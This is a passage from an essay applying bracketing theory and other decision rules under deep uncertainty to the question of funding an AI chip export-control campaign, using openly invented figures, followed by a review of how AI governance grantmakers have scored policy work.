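Kollin and colleagues don't discuss chip controls or AI races. The following application to the running example is not theirs, and its figures are invented.

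We can divide the people the campaign affects into those living in the next decade and those who come later, and treat each group as one location. The first group receives the whole direct benefit of 10. The race effect falls on both groups, and its total expected value still ranges from −30 to +20, depending on the probability distribution. We also assume that a distribution that is bad for one group is bad for the other.

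| | Race effect on people in the next decade | Their total | Race effect on later people | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild near-term effect | −4 to +3 | +6 to +13 | −26 to +17 | −20 to +30 |
| Strong near-term effect | −12 to +8 | −2 to +18 | −18 to +12 | −20 to +30 |

In the first row, the campaign is clearly good for people in the next decade. It is unclear whether its effect on later people, or its total effect on everyone, is good or bad. People in the next decade are therefore the only bracket-set, so bracketing favours the campaign.

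In the second row, the campaign might do the first group more harm than good. It is unclear whether the campaign is better or worse on balance for either group, or for both together, so there is no bracket-set and bracketing gives no verdict.

The overall range is the same in both rows, but the verdict depends on where the race effect falls, because bracketing sets aside whole locations, along with every effect there. A donor can't remove race effects from the sum and keep the direct benefit, since the race may harm the same people the campaign aims to protect. Chinese restrictions on rare-earth magnets or a war over Taiwan, for example, would affect people now.

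To use bracketing, the donor still has to estimate part of the race effect. In this example, the campaign passes only if the race effect on people in the next decade is no worse than −10. This is easier to estimate than the rivalry's effect on the whole future, but the earlier sections suggest that it is still hard.

Bracketing the race effect is especially hard for a donor who thinks AGI will arrive soon. If a careless race could lead to a loss of control over AI within ten years, the worst of the race effect would fall on people already alive. Expecting AGI soon makes the campaign seem more urgent, but also makes it less likely that bracketing would justify funding it.

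### What counts as a location

The two-group calculation depends on what we count as the locations of value, which the theory doesn't settle. A campaign that changes the law affects who is born, as does helping the old lady across the road, and after a few generations the population is almost entirely different from what it would have been. This is a problem for using people as the locations, though they might seem the obvious choice.

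Suppose one person will exist and be happy only if the donor funds the campaign, and another only if the donor doesn't. If not existing counts as zero, the first person gives a clear reason to fund the campaign and the second a clear reason not to. With huge numbers of such people on both sides, the maximal bracket-sets would probably conflict. If not existing has no value that can be compared with a life, it isn't clear what to compare.

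Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead. A given square mile in 2200 may contain happy people whether or not the campaign goes ahead, and the donor can't tell whether the campaign would make things better or worse there. Bracketing can then set that region aside. This gives clearer verdicts, but a square mile can't suffer or flourish, so it seems odd to give it a role that people have in ordinary moral thinking. They also mention that people could be kept as locations by matching someone in one possible future with a counterpart who plays a similar role in another.

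Impartial Partially quotes an earlier worry of DiGiovanni's that a donor could divide up the consequences in many ways. One donor might be sure only that bed nets save lives, while another might be sure only that they make some wonderful distant future less likely, with each clueless about everything else. Impartial Partially replies that it is natural to divide the consequences by person, as long as the donor considers everything that would happen to each one. This rules out some arbitrary groupings, but it doesn't by itself settle what to do about people who exist only if the donor makes a particular choice.

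How finely we divide the locations also matters. For example, in the case of the strong near-term effect, where bracketing gave no verdict, we could split the first group by where people live.

| People in the next decade | Direct benefit | Race effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside East Asia | 8 | −5 to +4 | +3 to +12 |
| In East Asia | 2 | −7 to +4 | −5 to +6 |
| Both | 10 | −12 to +8 | −2 to +18 |

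People outside East Asia now form a bracket-set, and no larger group has a clear comparison. Bracketing therefore favours the campaign, even though nothing about the world has changed. It also sets aside the people a war over Taiwan would hit first, which many donors would find hard to accept. Kollin and colleagues can't avoid this result by insisting on large groups, because they want locations to be fine enough to distinguish small regions or episodes within a life.

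### When maximal bracket-sets conflict

Dividing people into finer groups can also remove a verdict. Suppose the controls help one group by 6 to 13 units and harm another by 2 to 9 units. The second group might be workers in industries that Beijing targets when it retaliates. The total for both groups is between −3 and +11, so the comparison is unclear when they are combined. If adding later people doesn't resolve this, the two groups are separate maximal bracket-sets with opposite verdicts, and the donor gets no guidance.

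This problem arises in the malaria example with the original range of 30 to 80 per cent. The effects on the two children favour the nets, while the effects on the sick child and future generations favour the wish. Both pairs are maximal, so the rule gives no verdict.

Kollin and colleagues allow that there may be other reasonable ways to combine the verdicts of conflicting sets. Impartial Partially asks why every set must agree, and why a set containing one person should have the same veto as a set containing almost everyone. Letting larger sets outvote smaller ones would produce a verdict in more cases, but the donor would then have to defend a voting rule as well as a choice of locations.

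A policy as broad as chip controls probably creates many conflicts between groups. For example, Nvidia's shareholders lose from lower sales and Huawei's shareholders benefit from higher sales, whatever happens to AI. Such effects matter only if the other clear effects don't outweigh them. If they do, the donor can combine the groups and still get a clear answer.

### Whether an unclear effect gives no reason

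The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to principles like the one behind bracketing. He argues that when neither option is clearly better for someone, the reasons on the two sides aren't exactly balanced, so a small extra reason for one option needn't decide the choice, just as a bonus of 1 unit didn't decide the donor's choice earlier.

Kollin and colleagues reply that the objection assumes a way of weighing reasons that they reject. In the bottom-up version, for example, if it is unclear which option is better for someone, the effects on that person give no reason to choose either. They admit that they still have to justify bracketing, and do so by arguing that it gives the right answer in cases like the malaria nets.

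This answers Hedden well enough to keep bracketing defensible, but the theory still depends on intuitions about cases. Many people feel strongly that they should save the child from malaria despite the unknown effects on the distant future. Far fewer would have as strong an intuition about a chip ban, so the malaria case gives a donor only limited reason to trust bracketing when evaluating the campaign.

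DiGiovanni had also doubted that a bracketed verdict is as morally urgent as one where the other effects really cancel out, since the bracketed effects still matter. Impartial Partially compares this to saving a life when doing so will also cause either an enormous benefit or an equally enormous harm, with equal probability. Most people who maximise expected value would save the life without feeling that the gamble made it less urgent. The comparison only partly answers the doubt, because they know that the gamble's expected value is zero, while the donor does not know this about the race effect.

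### Choices that go in a circle

Bracketing can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two people and an event of unknown probability. The table lists what the first and second person get.

| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 2 | 2 and 10 |
| B | 1 and 20 | 1 and 2 |
| C | 0 and 10 | 0 and 20 |

When the donor compares A with B, only the first person's outcome is clear, so A wins. B beats C for the same reason. But C is better than A for the second person by at least 8 units, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2, so C beats A. The rankings form a circle because the rule sets aside different people in different comparisons.

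One objection is that "better than" cannot, by definition, go in a circle. Kollin and colleagues answer that their ranking can be about what to choose instead of what is better. Another objection is that a donor facing all three options would have no permissible choice, since each option loses to another. They suggest a rule that permits all three but excludes any option if another option beats it and also beats everything it beats. For example, the rule would exclude a slightly worse copy of A.

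A more serious objection is that a circle could lead a donor to give up value for nothing. Suppose the donor starts with A and receives three offers: a slightly worse copy of A, then B, then C. Accepting any offer ends the sequence. A donor who reasons backwards expects to choose C over A at the last offer, and so to choose B over C at the second. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B. The donor prefers the worse copy of A to B and accepts it, although they could have kept A by refusing all three offers.

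To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues apply bracketing to whole plans. The donor first discards any plan that is clearly worse in total than another available plan, without bracketing anyone. C has a higher total than A or A's worse copy whatever happens, so only the plans that end in B or C remain. The donor then uses bracketing to choose between these, and picks B.

The donor has to choose B over the worse copy of A, even though bracketing alone would favour the copy. This seems reasonable, since the top-down version was meant to follow the total whenever it is clear. Circular rankings are also a smaller problem for the running example than the choice of locations, which can change the verdict even when there are only two options.

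### Learning before deciding

Donors can also pay for research before they choose. In the earlier case with the mild near-term effect, imagine that only the two extremes can happen. With probability *p*, the campaign is worth +6 to people in the next decade and −26 to later people. Otherwise it is worth +13 to the first group and +17 to the second. The donor accepts any *p* from 0.3 to 0.8.

A study would reveal which is true, at a cost of 1 unit to people in the next decade. The donor can fund the campaign now, or pay for the study and fund the campaign only if the news is good. Waiting for the study changes the expected value as follows:

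- For people in the next decade, the change is −1 − 6*p*, which is between −5.8 and −2.8.
- For later people, it is 26*p*, which is between +7.8 and +20.8.
- For everyone, it is 20*p* − 1, which is between +5 and +15.

The total is clearly positive, so bracketing favors the study. This comparison includes later people, although the comparison between the campaign and doing nothing left them out.

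But a study of the race could also affect the race, since both governments might read it. If this side effect is worth anything from −10 to +10 to later people, waiting changes their total by between −2.2 and +30.8 and everyone's total by between −5 and +25, so neither change has a clear sign any more. A donor who uses bracketing sets later people aside and considers only that the study makes people in the next decade worse off, so they should skip the study and fund the campaign immediately.

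That is a bad result, because the study could prevent a loss of 20 units. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that their rule may not recommend getting information even when that seems necessary. Such information might let the donor assess a group previously set aside. They think another version of the rule might do better, but they don't provide one.

### Unawareness

The calculations so far assume that the donor can at least list the ways a campaign might help or harm people. Unawareness means not having thought of some possibilities that matter. A donor can know that such possibilities exist without knowing what they are.

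A donor can represent them by adding a catchall possibility, "something I haven't thought of", but there is no principled way to decide how likely it is or how good or bad it would be. Kollin and colleagues conclude that unawareness should widen the range of probabilities a donor accepts. They also point out, following Friederich, that attempts to reduce catastrophic risks can backfire. Research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a biological weapon, and warnings about a danger could show malicious people how to cause harm.

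DiGiovanni applies this to the effects a donor hopes to keep as well as those the donor hopes to set aside. If the mechanisms behind an intended benefit are complex and unfamiliar enough, the donor may be clueless about that benefit too. The campaign's direct benefit depends on a reckless developer getting fewer chips and becoming less dangerous as a result. But a chip shortage could also lead that developer to find more efficient methods, which others could copy. A donor who has thought of that mechanism can include it, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

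Suppose the donor thinks that overlooked mechanisms could change the campaign's value to people in the next decade by 7 units in either direction. In the mild case, the total for these people was between +6 and +13. It is now between −1 and +20, so bracketing no longer recommends the campaign.

Bed nets are less vulnerable to this problem because people understand how a net prevents malaria, and researchers can count how many children survive. Nobody has seen how chip controls affect the arrival of AGI. This is why Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over attempts to shape the distant future.

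The difference matters because the donor could spend the money elsewhere. Suppose malaria bed nets would reliably give people in the next decade 8 units. Even without the allowance for overlooked mechanisms, the campaign would then be between 2 units worse and 5 units better for them than the nets, so bracketing wouldn't recommend it over the nets. If the nets were worth 14 units, bracketing would recommend the nets, even to a donor who had adopted it to defend AI governance work.

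Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill think there is a limit to how uncertain a reasonable person can be. For example, they doubt that anyone could reasonably accept a probability distribution on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100, though they are less sure of this than they would be if the figure were someone's single best guess. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. They accept that human extinction would clearly be bad, but a donor can know that without knowing whether a particular action makes extinction less likely. The two sides of the debate over chip controls disagree about whether the controls do.

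There is also an indirect answer to the worry about unawareness. In DiGiovanni's argument, a donor who prefers one option needs grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that a donor might reach the same verdict as that reasoner without listing every mechanism. This might be possible if, for instance, similar policies had usually done more good than one would expect from their known mechanisms. Such a record could support some kinds of governance work, but there is no record of how chip controls turn out once a country has AGI.

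## Comparing ways to score a governance project

Two donors who agree on every fact about the chip campaign can still score it differently if they use different rules. The table scores the running example under six rules. The direct benefit is 10, the race effect is either −30 or +20, and *p* is the probability that the race effect is −30.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the direct benefit | +10 | Fund |
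| Use an even best guess (*p* = 0.5) | +5 | Fund |
| Require agreement across all plausible probabilities (*p* from 0.3 to 0.8) | −10 to +15 | No verdict |
| Bracket | Depends on who is affected | Fund if the near-term race effect is mild, no verdict if it is strong |
| Judge by the worst case | −20 | Reject |
| Find the break-even point | Zero at *p* = 0.6 | Fund if the bad outcome is less than 60 per cent likely |

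"Fund" here means only that the campaign is better than doing nothing. A funder who picks a rule after seeing these results can justify almost any decision, so it's better to pick the rule before looking at the project.

### The break-even point

The campaign's expected value is still 30 − 50*p*, which is zero when *p* is 60 per cent. For any direct benefit *B*, possible harm *H* and possible gain *G*, the formula is

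break-even *p* = (*B* + *G*) / (*H* + *G*).

The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 60% |
| Direct benefit is 5.5, because nobody is likely to spend the lead on caution | 51% |
| Direct benefit is zero | 40% |
| Good race effect is only +5 | 43% |
| Bad race effect is −60 | 38% |

With the original race effects, the campaign is worth funding if *p* is below 40 per cent, even with no direct benefit, and not worth funding if *p* is above 60 per cent. So the direct benefit, which a funder can estimate best, changes the decision only if *p* is between 40 and 60 per cent.

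A break-even point can be more useful than a score because it shows which disagreements affect the funding decision. A colleague who puts *p* at 0.2 scores the campaign at +20, and one who puts it at 0.5 scores it at +5, but both would fund it. They can spend their time instead on the estimate of a colleague who says 0.7 and would not fund it. The funder can also record the break-even point and return to it after events such as Beijing retaliating against a new rule or choosing not to.

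It doesn't give a value for *p*, though. A donor who finds every value from 0.3 to 0.8 equally defensible still has no answer, because 0.6 is inside that range. The fact that three-fifths of the range lies below 0.6 doesn't help, because relying on it would mean treating all the values as equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again. If outcomes between the two extremes are possible, the donor has to ask whether the expected race effect is better than −10.

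Most funders also have other uses for the money. If another grant of the same size would produce 8 units, the campaign is the better choice only if it is worth more than 8, which requires *p* to be below 44 per cent.

### Ignoring bad race effects but counting good ones

Suppose a funder scores the chip campaign at 10, leaving out the danger of provoking Beijing because it is too speculative. Another applicant wants to hold meetings between American and Chinese scientists, which would produce 2 units of useful research and might add another 15 in expectation by making a treaty more likely. If the funder ignores race effects for both projects, the meetings score 2 and the campaign scores 10. Scoring the meetings at 17 and the campaign at 10 would count race effects for the meetings but not for the campaign.

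Campaigners can make the same mistake within one project, for example by claiming that controls will persuade Beijing to negotiate while dismissing the risk of retaliation as guesswork.

Applying the rule strictly would lead the funder to give most of its money to projects that were never meant to ease the rivalry, because nearly all the value of work on treaties comes from easing it. The funder could try to avoid this by counting a treaty as a direct benefit whenever the applicant intends one. But hardly anyone intends to provoke a race, so counting only intended effects would include most of the good race effects and leave out most of the bad ones.

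Bracketing also has to be applied consistently. A funder who sets aside people living after the next decade when judging the chip campaign has to set aside the same people when judging the scientists' meetings, even if they would receive most of a treaty's benefits.

### When the benefit and the harm share a cause

So far the direct benefit has been 10 whatever happens to the race. The two are probably linked, because the chip shortage that restrains a reckless developer also angers Beijing. If the controls work well, both effects should be large.

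They could also be linked the other way. If controls provoke a Chinese crash programme in chipmaking, the reckless developer might eventually get all the chips it wants, so the benefit would disappear just when the race got worse. The table compares the two possibilities, again with invented figures.

| | Direct benefit if the race effect is bad | Direct benefit if it is good | Worst total | Break-even *p* |
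|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 10 | 10 | −20 | 60% |
| Effective controls provoke Beijing | 18 | 2 | −12 | 65% |
| Provocation defeats the controls | 2 | 18 | −28 | 58% |

All three rows give +5 if *p* is 0.5, so a funder whose best guess is 0.5 can ignore the link. The link matters to a funder who wants to count only the direct benefit. If *p* is 0.8, the expected direct benefit is 14.8 in the second row and 5.2 in the third. That funder can't know that the benefit is 10 without estimating *p*, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

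### Opposite campaigns, combined projects and worst cases

Scores based on a best guess should be consistent across opposite campaigns. If tightening the controls is worth +5 and a repeal would exactly undo it, a campaign for repeal is worth −5, and a funder who pays for both gets no net benefit. Funding research by people who disagree can still be useful, because the research might show who is right.

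A rule that requires agreement across all plausible probabilities gives no verdict on either campaign. The rule doesn't favour doing nothing, but a funder without a verdict usually turns the applicant down.

That rule can also go wrong when a funder judges projects one at a time. Suppose the funder could also pay for work on a crisis hotline, which is most valuable if the controls make relations worse. Say it is worth 50*p* − 20, or between −5 and +20 for the same range of *p*. The hotline gets no verdict on its own, and neither does the campaign. Together they are worth

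(30 − 50*p*) + (50*p* − 20) = 10

whatever *p* is. Few real projects would offset each other so neatly, but a funder worried about a campaign's race effect should look for a second grant that would pay off if the worry proved correct.

Judging a campaign only by its worst case ignores what could be lost by rejecting it. Rejecting the campaign forgoes 30 units if the race effect would have been good, while funding it causes a loss of 20 if the effect is bad. A funder who wanted to minimise the largest possible mistake would therefore fund it. The worst-case rule also makes it too easy to object to a policy, since critics can always imagine a way for a policy that affects two nuclear powers to contribute to a war.

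### Adjusting for influence

The scores above assume that the campaign succeeds and that the policy wouldn't have happened without it. If the campaign's share of the policy is only a tenth, the expected value becomes 3 − 5*p*, which is still zero when *p* is 60 per cent. So a funder doesn't need a firm estimate of influence to judge whether a campaign does more good than harm.

The share of influence still matters for comparing grants. If another use of the money would produce 4 units, a campaign with full influence is better when *p* is below 52 per cent. A campaign with a tenth of the influence is never better, because it is worth at most 3 units.

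An advocate who changes a policy's form needs a separate calculation. Suppose the government is going to impose chip controls anyway. The version that officials have drafted has a direct benefit of 10 and an expected race effect of −15, so it is worth −5. An advocate persuades them to drop some provocative parts and offer Beijing talks. This lowers the direct benefit to 8 but improves the race effect to −6, so the policy is now worth +2. Her contribution is

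2 − (−5) = +7.

If the final version were harmful, with a value of −1, she would still have contributed +4. Multiplying the policy's value by her share of the influence would give her a negative score, even though she made the policy less harmful. The same method can give a positive score to an advocate who makes a good policy worse by making it broader and more hostile. To judge the officials who extended the 2022 plan from chipmaking equipment to AI chips, for example, we would need to know what the extension added.

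### How grantmakers have scored policy work

The clearest public method comes from Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), by Luke Muehlhauser. He uses "sign uncertainty" to mean not knowing whether achieving a goal would be good or bad. His example is a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. If it otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, or one unit per $50,000.

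This is an ordinary best guess, as Muehlhauser says, combined with a minimum return that every grant has to meet. In his example, the grant does more good than harm as long as the chance of harm is below 40 per cent. But if the foundation required a minimum return of one unit for every $40,000 (a figure invented here), it could accept at most a 15 per cent chance of harm.

Muehlhauser reported that uncertainty about whether a goal would help or harm was often enough to rule it out, and that he encountered this uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other work. The foundation therefore favoured research, training, advice for governments, and a few goals it had come to think were good. This is a sensible way to learn more before backing contested goals, but the people who receive the training and give the advice eventually back such goals themselves.

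CSET, the Georgetown institute whose staff later worked on the chip rules, shows how that can happen. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the $55 million grant that launched it in January 2019. The foundation thought security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority, and it hoped better advice would reduce dangers such as arms-race dynamics. The foundation's list of reservations included useless advice, premature regulation and the possible departure of CSET's director, Jason Matheny, but not the possibility that CSET would make the race worse.

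So the foundation's write-up included a good effect on the race but left out a bad one. Few people in 2019 could have predicted the 2022 controls, though, and the foundation expected there to be problems it hadn't thought of. It gave CSET another $46.9 million in two grants in 2021.

The foundation later became more confident about one part of the race effect. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser's doubts from 2020, then say it is very important for democracies to keep their AI advantage over authoritarian countries. They also list inadvertent escalation between countries among the risks that worry them, but they don't weigh it against that advantage. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology for an "AI Chip Export Control Initiative".

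Smaller funders mostly rely on judgment. In a discussion of the *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a fund manager guessed that 5 to 20 per cent of grant evaluations included explicit rough calculations. The fund has since closed, and EA Funds names the Transformative AI Fund as its replacement in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund promises "a careful eye towards dangerous downside risks" in *Our grantmaking process*.

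One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said she set a much higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers than for policy research. Her worries included harmful policies and safety becoming a partisan issue. She often asked people who worked in policy for advice, and a negative opinion usually meant no grant. A critic feared that if several experts had a veto, almost nothing would be funded. If five experts each independently object to 30 per cent of projects, only 17 per cent get past all five. The manager replied that the fund rarely asked more than one or two. Another critic complained that funders almost never considered the risk of not acting, which the worst-case rule also leaves out.

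Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains five grants totalling more than $1 million by their expected benefits, and does not estimate a race effect or any other harm. Any race effect is probably small enough to ignore for the three grants that support testing of AI models. The effect of the $301,600 grant to Future Matters is less certain, because Future Matters helps about 130 organisations align their strategies on AI policy and biosecurity, and the effect depends on which strategies they choose.

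Individual donors can be franker about their doubts. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) worried that the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, seemed to encourage an arms race by warning that an adversary might reach AGI first. He didn't think the group meant to, and he wanted to learn more before deciding. He also listed chip export restrictions as helpful because they make it easier to regulate how people use chips, but he didn't mention that they might encourage a race too. His two judgments could both be right, but only if the group's warnings do more to provoke a race than the restrictions do.

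His earlier review, *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), warns that bad policy work can backfire. It also includes a rough model in which donations to policy work are about three times as cost-effective as donations to technical research. He admits that he chose policy before building the model and would have changed the model if its results had contradicted that choice. Many funders probably use numbers this way without saying so.

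Open Philanthropy also paid for a survey of expert opinion, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. Researchers wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022, just as the first chip rules came out, and 107 replied. They asked how respondents would feel about money going to each of 53 goals, and they share the results only on request. An overall feeling about a goal reflects views on its direct benefit, its race effect and its chance of success, so a funder trying to find a break-even point would learn more by asking about each separately.
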